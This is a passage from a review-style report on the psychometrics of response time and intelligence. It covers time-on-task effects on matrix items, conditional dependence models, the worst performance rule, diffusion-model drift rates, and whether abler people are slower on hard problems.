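Most of these analyses estimate a person's ability and their time-on-task effect from the same answers, which could by itself produce a correlation between the two. Krämer and colleagues checked this by measuring ability with the other three tests. People who scored higher on those tests still tended to have more negative time-on-task effects on the matrix items, but the correlation was only −0.22. The researchers also describe an analysis of digital reading in 19 countries that measured ability with a separate test of print reading and difficulty by the number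 of navigation steps. In that analysis, slow answers were more accurate on average, especially when weak readers faced demanding tasks.

On the science test, the relationship between speed and accuracy was not noticeably different for harder questions. Krämer and colleagues suggest that knowledge questions are usually hard because people never learned the answer, not because they take more steps to work out. Difficulty did matter for the general-knowledge questions in Coane and Umanath (2021), *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*. In their multiple-choice experiment, 196 people aged 55 or over answered one of four sets of questions, 421 in all, with no time limit. Right answers took 9.4 seconds on average and wrong ones 10.7. Right answers were clearly faster on the easier half of the questions, but wrong answers were slightly faster on the hardest quarter.

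That reversal is weak evidence, partly because it only just reached statistical significance. People also got only 29 per cent of the hardest questions right, and blind guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed blindly, about four in five of these right answers were guesses. The comparison would then be mostly between lucky and unlucky guesses, and would reveal little about people who knew the answer.

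In *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) examined 29 data sets from cognitive tasks and found no relationship between response time and accuracy that held in all of them. When a person spent a little longer than usual, accuracy rose in some data sets but not in others, and the relationship sometimes depended on difficulty. Response time was usually a weak predictor of whether an answer was right.

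An effect like −0.65 can still predict only weakly whether a single answer is right, because difficulty and ability matter much more. In the Raven data, one extra rule in a problem lowered the odds of a right answer by about as much as taking three and a half times as long. The problem itself and the person's other answers are better predictors of whether an answer is right than the time it took.

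### The time left over after ability and speed

A raw response time depends on the person's usual pace, how long the item takes most people, and anything unusual about this person on this item. Goldhammer and colleagues acknowledge in the 2014 study that β in the regression above may therefore partly reflect whether more able people work more slowly in general or whether harder items take longer. Letting the effect vary by person and by item helps to separate these influences, but the slower answers to any one item still come mostly from people who are slow throughout the test.

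The psychometrician Wim van der Linden proposed a model in 2007 that separates them more completely. Bolsinova, Tijmstra and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional Dependence between Response Time and Accuracy*, write a simple version as two equations:

accuracy score = ability − difficulty + leftover accuracy

log response time = time intensity − speed + leftover time

The answer is right if the accuracy score, which is a hidden quantity, exceeds zero. Time intensity is the time an item typically takes, on a log scale. Psychometricians call this the hierarchical model because a second level describes how ability and speed vary together across people, and how difficulty and time intensity vary together across items.

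The second equation defines "fast for this person on this item". Suppose a hard matrix item typically takes 60 seconds. Someone who usually needs two-thirds of the typical time should take about 40 seconds, so answering in 12 is far quicker than expected. Someone who usually needs a fifth of the typical time should take 12 seconds, so that speed is normal for them.

Van der Linden's original model assumes conditional independence, which means that leftover time and leftover accuracy are unrelated. If that were true, response time would not help predict whether an answer is right once the person's ability and speed and the item's difficulty and time intensity were known. Researchers can test for a remaining link, called conditional dependence, by allowing leftover time and leftover accuracy to correlate, or by adding leftover time to the equation for accuracy.

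In the studies that De Boeck and Jeon review, answers that are fast even after these adjustments are generally more accurate, so the pattern is not just a result of using raw response times. The link is strongest on easy items and weaker on hard ones, and on the hardest items slower answers are sometimes more accurate. The general pattern holds for children and adults, in educational and intelligence tests, in low-stakes and high-stakes tests, and with open-ended and multiple-choice questions. But Krämer and colleagues cite an exception, a high-stakes arithmetic test on which slower answers were more accurate overall, though the difference was smaller for able people and easy items.

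### Two kinds of answer, or a curve?

Assuming a single effect of response time may be too simple if people answer in more than one way. Response-class models sort the answers to a test into a fast class and a slow class, and allow each item to have a different difficulty in each. The same person can have answers in both classes. Some versions divide the classes at a fixed time, while in others a shorter response time only makes an answer more likely to belong to the fast class.

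Suppose a person has an ability of 0, and an item has a difficulty of −0.5 in the fast class and +0.3 in the slow class. By the usual formula, the person has a 62 per cent chance of answering correctly in the fast class and a 43 per cent chance in the slow class. According to De Boeck and Jeon, real items tend to be easier in the fast class. Krämer and colleagues summarise one analysis of a block-design puzzle in which children's slow answers were also less accurate. But they also report two analyses in which slow answers to matrix items were more often right, while time made little or no difference on verbal analogies.

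De Boeck and Jeon point out that in these models, ability in the fast class is almost the same as ability in the slow class. People who do well when they answer quickly also do well when they answer slowly. The models therefore don't establish that people have separate fast and slow ways of reasoning. Two processes could draw on the same ability, but we would also expect this result if people used one process that sometimes went smoothly and sometimes didn't.

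Chen and colleagues, whose work De Boeck and Jeon describe, found that accuracy first rises with leftover time and then falls. The peak comes earlier on tests that depend more on knowledge and later on tests that depend more on reasoning. Two other studies, one of them on digital reading, also found curved relationships. *Speed accuracy tradeoff?* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper on 29 data sets, reported that among very quick answers, the slower ones were typically more accurate.

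A curve like this could reconcile some of the conflicting results, because a straight line would slope upwards through the early part and downwards through the later part. The sign of the time-on-task effect would then depend partly on how many hasty answers a study included. Krämer and colleagues removed all answers under five seconds, which may be why a curve explained hardly any more of the variation in their matrix data than a straight line did, although it fitted better.

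De Boeck and Jeon suggest that the curve arises because people weigh the effort of continuing against the chance of finding the answer. That chance is good early on, but once they have tried the promising ideas, continuing seems less and less worthwhile. A mixture of different kinds of attempts could also produce the curve, without anyone weighing effort. Rapid guesses would lower accuracy at the fast end, attempts that had gone wrong would lower it at the slow end, and most successful attempts would fall in between.

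### Why slow answers are often wrong

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that an item can be easy for one person and hard for another of equal ability. Suppose half of a group have met a matrix rule before. They take 20 seconds and are right 90 per cent of the time, while the others take 40 seconds and are right 50 per cent of the time. Familiarity with the rule would explain both the speed and the accuracy of the faster half, and they wouldn't become less accurate if they waited another 20 seconds.

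Lapses of attention would have a similar effect, because they make answers slower and less accurate, as in the diffusion model. De Boeck and Jeon add that the most attractive answer to a hard item may be wrong, so people could reach it sooner when they concentrate better. That would explain why the advantage of fast answers shrinks or reverses on hard items, but it doesn't readily explain why slow answers were better on the verbal test, where the right answer was usually the more popular one.

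Bolsinova and colleagues explain why it is hard to tell lapses from differences in familiarity. If Ben does unusually badly on item 14, perhaps he was distracted, or perhaps the item was especially hard for him. Both possibilities enter the equations in the same way, so we can't separate them statistically if he attempts each item only once.

The theory of automatic and controlled thinking correctly predicted how the effect would change with ability and difficulty, but it was wrong about the effect's average direction for Raven's matrices. Its supporters can reply that the students found the items easy and so needed less controlled thinking. Krämer and colleagues add that able people may work out the rules on early items and reuse them later. Both suggestions are reasonable, but none of the studies of matrix items measured whether an answer was automatic. If the only evidence of automatic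 thinking is that an item was easy, the theory adds little to the finding that difficulty matters. Matrix answers in the study of medical applicants also took 54 seconds on average, which is long for an automatic process.

An older result is hard to explain by difficulty alone. Hornke studied an adaptive matrix test, which chooses items that are moderately hard for each person, so that everyone gets about half of them right. Goldhammer and colleagues report in their Raven study that wrong answers on Hornke's test still took longer than right ones, though the gap was smaller for less able people.

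Cognitive load theory gives a more specific account of what makes an item hard for someone. People can keep only a limited amount in mind. If a matrix item has one rule, they may see the whole solution together. If it has four, they have to set three aside while they work on the fourth, and anyone who doesn't take the time to go through them all will get the item wrong. The theory predicts that slow answers are more often right than fast ones when the load exceeds the person's capacity, and that this happens on easier items for weaker people. The online study of 478 adults found this pattern. In the study of medical applicants, the ten groups disagreed most about weaker people on items of medium difficulty, where the load might be close to their capacity. But Krämer and colleagues conclude that load explains differences within a test better than differences between tests, and the verbal result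 supports this.

The answer options may also make misunderstandings lead to slow errors and half-finished solutions lead to fast ones. In the triangle problem from the start of the report, the missing cell holds three triangles. Someone who expects a square won't find one among plausible options, and may keep searching for a long time before choosing something wrong. Someone who has noticed only that the cell must hold triangles may see an option with two triangles and choose it at once, because it seems to confirm their partial solution. Goldhammer and colleagues explained the slow errors in the Raven study this way.

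The researchers tested this idea on 20 items by comparing the kinds of mistakes people made. Just under half of all errors were incomplete solutions. On items where such errors were more common, fast answers had less of an advantage, as the explanation predicts. Once the researchers took this into account, the number of rules no longer made a clear difference to that advantage. But they described the analysis as exploratory, and 20 items are few for separating two related influences.

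Goldhammer and colleagues proposed a stronger test, which compares multiple-choice items with ones that people answer by building the missing figure. The medical applicants built their own answers, and their effect of −0.60 was close to the −0.65 in the Raven study. The comparison isn't exact because the two studies differed in their items and participants. But it shows that slow errors are common even when there are no options to search through, so tempting options can't be the main reason for them.

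Rapid guessing makes fast answers less accurate, so it can't explain why they are usually more often right than slow ones. Guessing after a long struggle could help explain it, because it makes slow answers less accurate. Hornke suggested that people who get an item wrong may go over its details repeatedly, forget some of them and finally pick an answer at random.

Guessing is a more serious problem for the claim that slow answers are better on hard items. Weaker people have the most reason to give up early on these items. As in the earlier guessing example, this would make slow answers more accurate on average even if spending longer on a genuine attempt made no difference. It could produce the positive effect among the weakest medical applicants, because the five-second cutoff would miss many who gave up and leave their failures in the data as fast wrong answers. Many applicants may have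 given up, since the practice session had no consequences for them.

I am more confident that fast answers are more often right on easy items than that careful work explains why the pattern reverses on hard ones.

### Can the effect be measured for one person?

An average effect may hide large differences between people. In the matrix data from Krämer and colleagues, the estimated spread of individual effects around the average of −0.60 implies that slower answers were more likely to be right for roughly a quarter of applicants. If a tester could identify these people, response times would be much more useful, because a quick answer would count against them but in favour of other applicants.

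Each person's effect is hard to measure. Krämer and colleagues split each test into two halves and estimated everyone's effect on each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.41 for matrix items, 0.40 for science, 0.22 for numerical reasoning and 0.04 for verbal reasoning, so a person's effect on one half of the verbal test barely predicted their effect on the other. A whole test gives a better estimate than half of one, and the standard correction for length raises the figure for matrix items to about 0.58, compared with a reliability of 0.94 for the matrix scores themselves.

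The reason is partly that each test had only 16 to 28 items. A tester can estimate someone's ability from the number of items they got right, but to estimate their time-on-task effect, the tester has to compare the accuracy of their faster and slower answers. A person who gets 14 of 16 items right makes only two errors, so one slow mistake can change the estimated effect considerably.

The effects also correlated only weakly across tests, at between 0.08 and 0.22. Unreliable measurement lowers such correlations, but it doesn't seem to fully explain why these are so weak. For matrix items and science, a rough correction raises the correlation from 0.16 to only about 0.28. The effect therefore seems to depend a great deal on the test, and there is little evidence that some people are generally "good when fast" and others "good when slow".

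Whether fast answers are more often right matters for proposals to include speed in test scores. De Boeck and Jeon describe a scoring rule by Maris and van der Maas under which a faster right answer earns more points, a faster wrong answer loses more points, and an answer that uses all the available time scores zero. People who know the rule in advance can decide how to work under it. If the rule were applied afterwards to people who didn't know it, it would treat a fast right answer as better evidence of ability than a slow one for everybody. That may be reasonable on an easy matrix item, but on a hard one it would give the least credit to someone who took the time to find all the rules behind the item.

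## Do people with higher g react faster on simple tasks?

The time someone spends on a matrix item depends on which rules they try, what mistakes they make and when they give up. Psychologists measure mental speed more directly by timing people on tasks that nearly everyone can do. People with higher intelligence scores are faster on these tasks on average, but the link is modest. Psychologists still disagree about whether speed is a cause of g.

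The idea goes back to Francis Galton, who tested the senses, movement speed and grip strength of thousands of volunteers in the late nineteenth century. According to *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning* (2026), these measures correlated poorly with any intuitive notion of intelligence, and even with one another.

### What the tasks time

A simple reaction task has one signal and one response. In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017), people rested a finger on a button and pressed it as soon as a zero appeared on a small screen. In the four-choice task, the screen showed 1, 2, 3 or 4, and people pressed the matching button. At about age 30, the average time was 290 milliseconds for the simple task and 539 for the four-choice task. Both times run from the signal to the press, so they include the finger's movement.

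The Jensen box, named after the psychologist Arthur Jensen, times the movement separately. Eight buttons, each with a small light above it, form a semicircle around a home button. The person holds down the home button until a light comes on, then moves to the button below that light. Researchers at first counted the time until the finger left the home button as decision time and the rest as movement time. But people can lift the finger before they have decided where to go, so part of the decision gets counted as movement. Masking the light can prevent this.

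The experimenter can also vary how many of the lights might come on. In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick showed that reaction time grows by about the same amount whenever the number of choices doubles, a relationship now known as Hick's law:

reaction time = a + b × log₂(number of choices)

If, for example, a is 300 milliseconds and b is 30, a person takes 300 milliseconds with one possible light, 330 with two, 360 with four and 390 with eight. Each doubling adds one "bit" of information, so b is the time the person needs to process one bit. Because a includes the time for seeing the light and moving the finger, b seemed an ideal measure of mental speed. Some researchers predicted that b would correlate with intelligence and that a would not. Early results supported this prediction, but Der and Deary report that in later work average times, even on the simple task, correlated more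 strongly with intelligence than b did.

The odd-man-out test uses the same box but turns on three lights at once. Two are close together, and the person presses the button for the third, which is further away. The person has to compare distances as well as react quickly.

Inspection time is the shortest exposure at which a person can reliably tell which of two lines is longer. The experimenter briefly shows two vertical lines joined at the top, then covers them with another pattern. The person can take as long as they like to answer, so inspection time is not a reaction time, and slow finger movements or a habit of pausing before answering don't affect it. Practice, strategy and attention do affect it.

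### How strong is the link?

*Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) combined 172 studies with 53,542 participants in total. Intelligence correlated with mental speed, and for some measures the correlation tended to be stronger on more complex tasks. Der and Deary quote the review's correlations as −0.22 for simple reaction time and −0.40 for eight-choice reaction time, which means that people with higher scores tend to take less time. Correlations for the odd-man-out test run from about −0.30 to −0.60. *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning* describes the correlations for inspection time as modest.

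Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. For eight-choice reaction time, 0.40 × 0.40 is 0.16, so reaction time accounts for 16 per cent of the variation in intelligence scores. The last column of the table expresses the same correlations another way, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

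| Task | Correlation | Shared variance | Chance that the faster of two people has the higher intelligence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction | −0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| Eight-choice reaction | −0.40 | 16% | 63% |
| Odd-man-out, strongest results | −0.60 | 36% | 70% |

A coin toss would pick the person with the higher score 50 per cent of the time.

Der and Deary's study is one of the better ones because its 2,196 participants, aged about 30, 50 or 69, came from representative samples of people in and around Glasgow. Reaction times correlated with scores on a general intelligence test at between −0.27 and −0.32 for simple reactions and between −0.44 and −0.53 for four-choice reactions, most strongly in the oldest group. Unreliable measurement explains part of the gap between the two tasks. When people repeat the tasks, their two averages correlate at 0.92 for four-choice reactions but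 only 0.67 for simple ones. Among the 50-year-olds, the standard correction for unreliability changes the simple correlation from −0.30 to about −0.38 and the four-choice correlation from −0.47 to about −0.51.

When Der and Deary pooled the three age groups, the four-choice correlation strengthened to −0.58, stronger than in any one group. Older people tend to be slower and to score lower, so a study that mixes ages partly measures the effects of ageing. When they allowed for age, the correlation weakened to −0.49.

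A more serious problem is that the intelligence test was partly a speed test, because it allowed only ten minutes for 65 questions, about nine seconds each. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* describes an attempt to remove the effect of time limits statistically. Reasoning still correlated with the part of mental speed that came from the complexity of the speed tasks, but not with basic speed, which correlated with how well people coped with the time limit. So the correlation between intelligence and speed on simple reactions may be due in good part to time limits, while the correlation for more complex tasks seems to reflect something else as well.

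### The worst performance rule

The link also depends on which of a person's reaction times we look at. *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning* gives an older account in which able people's fastest responses are not much faster than other people's, but they have fewer slow responses to raise their average. The resulting pattern is called the worst performance rule, which says that a person's slowest responses predict their intelligence better than their fastest ones do. *A Differential–Developmental Model (DDM)* describes how Larson and Alderton ranked young adults' reaction times from fastest to slowest and correlated them with intelligence. The correlation grew steadily towards the slow end.

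Schubert (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule*, combined 23 data sets with 3,767 participants. The average correlation with cognitive ability was −0.18 for the fastest responses, −0.28 for average ones and −0.33 for the slowest, which correspond to 3, 8 and 11 per cent of shared variance. Because most of the increase comes between the fastest and average responses, Schubert suggested that "not-best performance rule" would be a better name, as Welhaf, Smeekens and colleagues (2020) report in *The Worst Performance Rule, or the Not-Best Performance Rule?*. Schubert also found that the rule was stronger when the ability test measured speed than when it measured intelligence or memory. If the rule were a clue to the nature of g, it should be strongest in tests of general intelligence.

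The diffusion model predicts the rule if able people have higher drift rates, meaning that they accumulate evidence for the right answer faster. Suppose two people are equally cautious, with the boundary at 1, and their drift rates are 2 and 1. Leaving out non-decision time, the first person makes the fastest tenth of their decisions within 0.18 seconds and the second within 0.23, a difference of 0.05 seconds. The slowest tenth take at least 0.90 seconds for the first person and at least 1.52 for the second, a difference of 0.62 seconds. The difference is larger for slow decisions because a lower drift rate greatly delays decisions in which the total wanders before reaching a boundary, but hardly delays those in which noise happens to push it there quickly.

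Lapses of attention are another possible explanation. If less able people's minds wander more often, they will sometimes respond very late but can be as quick as anyone when they are paying attention. Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2021), in *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?*, had 85 people make 640 decisions about digits and stopped them about 90 times to ask whether their thoughts were on the task. They also measured lapses with questionnaires, a test of tapping in time and recordings of brain activity. Together, these measures accounted for the rule, although most had small or very small effects individually. A reanalysis of a much larger data set gave the same result.

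Welhaf and colleagues found more mixed results in data from 541 students. Working memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind while doing something else, correlated about equally with average and slowest response times. The tendency to mind-wander correlated more strongly with the slowest times. Lapses of attention may therefore explain the extra predictive power of very slow responses, but not why able people are faster on average.

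### Does evidence or caution go with ability?

Average reaction time depends on drift rate, caution and non-decision time, so its correlation with intelligence could come from any of them. Dutilh, Vandekerckhove and colleagues (2017), in *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, separated drift rate from caution under unusually strict conditions. They registered their analysis plan in advance. The analyst then built the models with the participants' ability scores shuffled, so that he could not adjust the models towards a preferred result.

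The 916 participants, aged 18 to 36, judged whether grids of 100 dots contained more black or more white ones. The easy grids had a 60–40 split and the hard ones 55–45. Instead of an intelligence test, Dutilh and colleagues used a set of working memory tasks whose scores correlate at 0.67 with Raven's matrices. People with better working memory had higher drift rates, with correlations of 0.24 on easy grids and 0.28 on hard ones. But they were no faster and, if anything, slightly slower. The worst performance rule did not appear. The data favoured its absence by about 6 to 1 on easy grids and 20 to 1 on hard ones, even after the researchers dropped an assumption that the data had contradicted.

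A difference in caution could produce this combination. Careful people might take longer over the dots and also do better on the memory tasks, which would hide the time they saved through better evidence. To check this, Dutilh and colleagues sorted people into ten groups by level of caution. The rule was still absent from nearly every group, so caution doesn't fully explain its absence. They suspect that selective publication has made the rule look more dependable than it is. Schubert's later meta-analysis could not include unreported results.

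In most other studies, drift rate also correlates with ability. Dutilh and colleagues list several that found a correlation with IQ or working memory, and one by Leite, using brightness and letter judgements, that found none with IQ. The evidence on caution is less consistent. *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences* attributes at least part of the correlation between caution and fluid intelligence to age differences. This could explain the inconsistency, since studies with different mixtures of ages would get different results. Age did not account for the correlation between drift rate and fluid intelligence.

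Two 2026 papers support the idea that drift rate reflects something general about a person. *Childhood Material Hardship Linked to Adolescent Neurocognition* summarises studies in which drift rates from very different tasks correlated at about 0.50 to 0.80 with a single common factor. In *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, a factor built from the drift rates of five tasks correlated with every other ability factor in the study, both initially and when people repeated the tests.

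Many psychologists call drift rate "processing speed". If that is right, these results are good evidence that able people think faster. But Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026) argue in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed* that drift rate measures only how fast the total moves towards the correct answer. Someone could take in information very quickly and still have a low drift rate if much of it was irrelevant to the task.

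Race models can separate these possibilities because each answer has its own running total of evidence. Suppose one person gathers 5 units of evidence a second for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, while another gathers 3 and 1. The first is faster overall, averaging 4 units a second against 2, but the difference between the right and wrong totals grows by 2 units a second for both. Weigard and colleagues call this difference efficiency. They fitted a diffusion model and a race model to data from more than 10,000 people in three samples and concluded that drift rate mainly reflects efficiency. If so, a correlation between drift rate and g means that people with higher g are better at picking out the evidence that matters, and it does not prove that their minds run faster.

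### Does mental speed cause intelligence?

Jensen proposed that differences in intelligence partly reflect differences in the speed of processing information. For example, if each rule in a four-rule matrix item starts to fade from memory once the solver has found it, a faster thinker has a better chance of combining all four before losing one. Small differences in speed could then produce large differences in what people can solve on any test that relies on memory.

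Correlations can't establish that faster processing causes better reasoning. A better test is to make people faster and see whether they reason better. Critics argue that speed training fails this test, because people who practise get faster at the trained task without gaining in general ability. This is a problem for the theory but doesn't refute it, because performance on inspection time tasks improves with practice and depends on strategy. People may therefore learn a trick that works on one task without becoming faster in general.

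A drug could avoid that problem. In *Faster, but not smarter* (2018), Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues compared the effects of nicotine, given through the skin, with those of a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was being given. They measured speed with Saul Sternberg's memory-scanning task, in which people hold a few items in mind and decide whether the next item shown is one of them. Nicotine shortened reaction times and brought forward the P3, a brain response that normally peaks about 300 milliseconds after a signal. Intelligence test scores did not change significantly, and the researchers concluded that the results contradict the theory that greater speed causes greater intelligence.

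That conclusion is too strong for the data. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference summary by the same researchers, reports 47 participants and a p-value of 0.078 for the effect on intelligence scores, not far above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The estimated effect size was 0.05, compared with 0.08 for reaction time. These statistics measure the size of a difference but not its direction, so the result could be a small gain or a small loss.

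The theory also predicts only a small gain. Suppose nicotine sped people up by a third of a standard deviation, and a −0.3 correlation between reaction time and intelligence was due entirely to speed. Scores would then rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, or 1.5 IQ points. If people's scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.9, an experiment with 47 people would miss this gain about two times in three. Defenders of the theory can also reply that speed may matter mostly over years, by helping a child learn more from each experience, which no single dose could test. The experiment counts against a large, immediate effect of speed on reasoning but doesn't rule out smaller or slower ones.

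Schubert and colleagues suggest that structural properties of the brain may affect both speed and intelligence. One candidate is white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant brain regions. In *Composite reaction time and variability correlate with whole-brain white-matter characteristics* (2026), white matter measures correlated only weakly with average reaction time (−0.18) and with how much a person's times varied (−0.21). If the same measures correlated at a plausible 0.3 with g, this shared cause would produce a correlation of only about −0.05 between reaction time and g. White matter as researchers now measure it can therefore explain only a small part of the link, though better brain measures might explain more.

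Sheppard and Vernon conclude from their review that the correlation between IQ and mental speed is substantially due to genetic influences shared by both. But genetic studies also don't show whether speed affects reasoning, because genes could affect the two separately, as the shared-cause account requires, or affect speed, which then affects reasoning.

Attention is the other main rival explanation. Mashburn et al. (2023) describe growing tension between researchers who explain intelligence by processing speed and those who explain it by executive attention, the ability to stay focused and resist distraction. According to process overlap theory, which takes the second view, different kinds of tests draw on some of the same executive processes, so a weakness in those processes limits a person's performance on all of them. This resembles Thomson's explanation of g. If the theory is right,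 slow reactions result from poor focus.

Studies that directly compare processing speed and executive attention as predictors of fluid intelligence have given conflicting results. One of the first, by Conway and colleagues (2002, cited in Mashburn et al.), found that working memory capacity, which includes executive attention, predicted fluid intelligence and processing speed did not. Some later studies favour speed. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* split performance on attention tasks into general speed and the part specific to executive control. The general speed factors correlated with fluid intelligence at −0.17 to −0.36, and the executive factors at 0.01 to −0.22. The fluid intelligence tests had time limits, which may have inflated the correlations for speed. Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024) go further in *The common factor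 of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information*, arguing that executive tasks have only the speed of taking in information in common.

The dispute may be partly about terminology. The evidence for "speed of information uptake" comes largely from drift rates, and if Weigard and colleagues are right, a drift rate mostly reflects how well someone separates relevant from irrelevant information. That is close to what other researchers mean by attention. The best-supported claim is that people with higher g gather better evidence per second, even in very easy decisions. Researchers don't yet know whether this makes them better at reasoning or whether both have a common source.

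### What easy tasks leave out

People could get nearly every answer right on all these tasks if they had enough time. On the Jensen box, the light shows which button to press. In the inspection time task, almost anyone with normal sight can tell which line is longer if the figure stays on the screen. People differ only in speed, because nobody has to discover a rule or work out what kind of answer would be correct. On a hard matrix item, by contrast, a person can look for ten minutes and still not see how the grid works.

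Differences in reaction speed are also tiny compared with differences in the time people spend on hard problems. Among the 50-year-olds in Der and Deary's study, the standard deviation of four-choice reaction time was 93 milliseconds. The two solvers at the start of the report took 12 and 70 seconds over the same matrix item. If one were 93 milliseconds slower on every mental step, it would take more than 600 steps in a row to produce that 58-second gap. It is much more likely that they tried different ideas, that one checked their work more, or that one guessed. Someone with excellent reactions can run out of ideas and guess as easily as anyone else.

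## Do people with higher g take longer on hard problems?

On some reasoning tests, people with higher g take longer on the hard items, although they are quicker on the easy items and on simple reaction tasks. Schirner and colleagues reported the best-known example. The pattern could reflect greater patience, but it could also arise if people with lower g never reach the hard items, get them right only by guessing, or see sooner that they can't solve them.

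### A matrix test that gets harder

Schirner and colleagues used data on 1,176 adults aged 22 to 35 from the Human Connectome Project, a large American study of healthy brains. The participants took a matrix test with 24 items arranged from easy to hard and no time limit. The researchers counted how many items each person solved and took the median time of that person's correct answers only. They calculated g from ten cognitive tasks. They also looked at two tests of simple speed, one involving card sorting and the other patterns.

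The table shows how these measures correlated. On the two speed tests, a higher score means that the person was faster.

| | g | Matrix items solved | Median time of right matrix answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix items solved | 0.79 | | |
| Median time of right matrix answers | 0.50 | 0.72 | |
| Speed on the card-sorting test | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Speed on the pattern test | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

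People with higher g were faster on the simple tests but took longer to reach correct answers on the matrix test. People's speed on the simple tests barely predicted how long they would take on a matrix item (the two values near zero in the last column).

Because g correlated at 0.79 with the matrix score, people with higher g in this study were largely those who did well on this one test. The first three correlations in the table imply that, among people who solved the same number of matrix items, g and response time would correlate at −0.16. People whose g was higher because of their other scores were therefore, if anything, slightly faster. Perhaps some of them hurried and solved fewer matrix items than they could have. Either way, the correlation of 0.50 depends on how many matrix items people solved.

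### The stopping rule

The test ends when someone gives five wrong answers in a row, so weaker test-takers often don't reach the hardest items. Suppose everyone takes 2 seconds on the first item, 4 on the second and so on, up to 48 seconds on the last. One person solves the first 8 items and then fails five in a row, while another solves the first 20. Their median times for right answers are 9 and 21 seconds, even though they would take the same time on any given item.

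Even without the stopping rule, the weaker person's right answers would still come mostly from the easy items, which take less time. The correlation of 0.72 between items solved and median time is therefore poor evidence that able people work more slowly.

Schirner and colleagues saw this difficulty and looked at each item separately. People with higher g and people with higher matrix scores gave their right answers faster on the first eight items and more slowly on the other sixteen. Everyone in each comparison had reached the same item, so the stopping rule can't explain why the direction changed.

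The differences between individuals are probably modest. Schirner and colleagues sorted 650 of the participants by g into 30 groups and published the group averages for the first and last items. The p-values imply correlations between these averages of about −0.73 on the first item and +0.74 on the last. But averaging about 22 people per group removes most of the variation between individuals, so a correlation of only about 0.2 between individuals would be enough to produce one of about 0.7 between groups.

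### Other reasoning tests

Zorowitz, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, found that better performers were slower on a test with no stopping rule. The 1,501 American adults in the study each answered 16 matrix items online, in sets of about equal difficulty. Each item had four options and a 30-second limit, with a clock counting down the last five seconds.

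After adjusting for age and gender, more able people took longer on average (correlation 0.43) and slowed down more as the items got harder (correlation 0.37). The lowest scorers worked at about the same pace whatever the difficulty. The limit of 30 seconds per item probably reduced these differences, because the average answer already took 16 seconds.

Results from school mathematics tests are less consistent. Majumdar and Bhaktha estimated an ability–speed correlation of −0.41 among 500 Canadian students who answered 12 items from PISA 2018, which means that more able students tended to work more slowly. An earlier analysis of PISA 2015 mathematics data found a correlation of only −0.2. Liu and Wang (2023), in *What Can We Learn from a Semiparametric Factor Analysis of Item Responses*, reanalysed those data with a model that allows the relationship to curve, and found a strong one. A correlation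 measures only how well a straight line fits, so it can understate a curved relationship. But Liu and Wang also cite several studies in which ability and speed hardly correlated.

*Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information*, however, reports that people who worked faster on a reasoning test had higher reasoning ability, with a standardised coefficient of 0.27. The coefficient fell to 0.11 when the analysis controlled for perceptual speed, so part of the link came from how quickly people take in simple visual information. Krämer and colleagues also note that the correlation between speed and ability is positive on some complex tests and negative on others.

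In *Faster on easy items, more accurate on difficult ones*, Dodonova and Dodonov (2013) studied items that were harder than the usual reaction tasks but easier than those in intelligence tests. They measured ability with Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Abler people were faster on the easy items and more accurate on the difficult ones. The speed result fits the first half of what Schirner and colleagues found, but the accuracy result does not show that abler people took longer on the difficult items.

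If more able people are faster than others on easy items and slower on hard ones, the correlation between ability and response time on a whole test will depend on its mix of items. The same group of people could show a negative correlation on an easy test and a positive one on a hard test. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

### Lucky guesses among the right answers

Looking at one item at a time ensures that everyone faces the same problem, but Schirner and colleagues timed only the right answers, and on a hard item many of the weaker people's right answers may be guesses. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Solving a hard item takes everyone 60 seconds. Anyone who can't solve it gives up and picks one of the five options after 15 seconds. The abler of two people can solve 60 per cent of such items and the weaker one 10 per cent. Out of 100 hard items each,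 we would expect:

| | Solved | Guessed correctly | Average time of right answers | Share of right answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler person | 60 | 8 | 55 seconds | 12% |
| Weaker person | 10 | 18 | 31 seconds | 64% |

The abler person's right answers take 24 seconds longer on average, although both people solve at the same speed and guess at the same speed. Even if the abler person needed only 50 seconds to solve an item, their right answers would average 46 seconds, which is still longer than the weaker person's average.

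Both people solve nearly all the easy problems and rarely guess, so the average time of their right answers reflects how fast they solve them. If the abler person solves problems faster, their average will be shorter. Lucky guesses could therefore produce the pattern Schirner and colleagues found, in which abler people were faster on easy problems but slower on hard ones.

Three studies found that abler and weaker people differ in how quickly they give wrong answers, which doesn't fit this explanation. In the example, every wrong answer is a guess that took 15 seconds, so both groups should give wrong answers equally fast.

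*Faster ≠ Smarter* describes a computer game in which 514 Czech children, aged about 10, balanced sea creatures on a beam. The children worked out the relative strength of each kind of creature from beams already in balance, then chose which of five groups would balance a new beam. The game had 29 items and no time limit, and nearly all the children answered every item. Each extra unit of ability went with about 13 per cent more time on wrong answers, but ability made no overall difference to the time spent on right answers.

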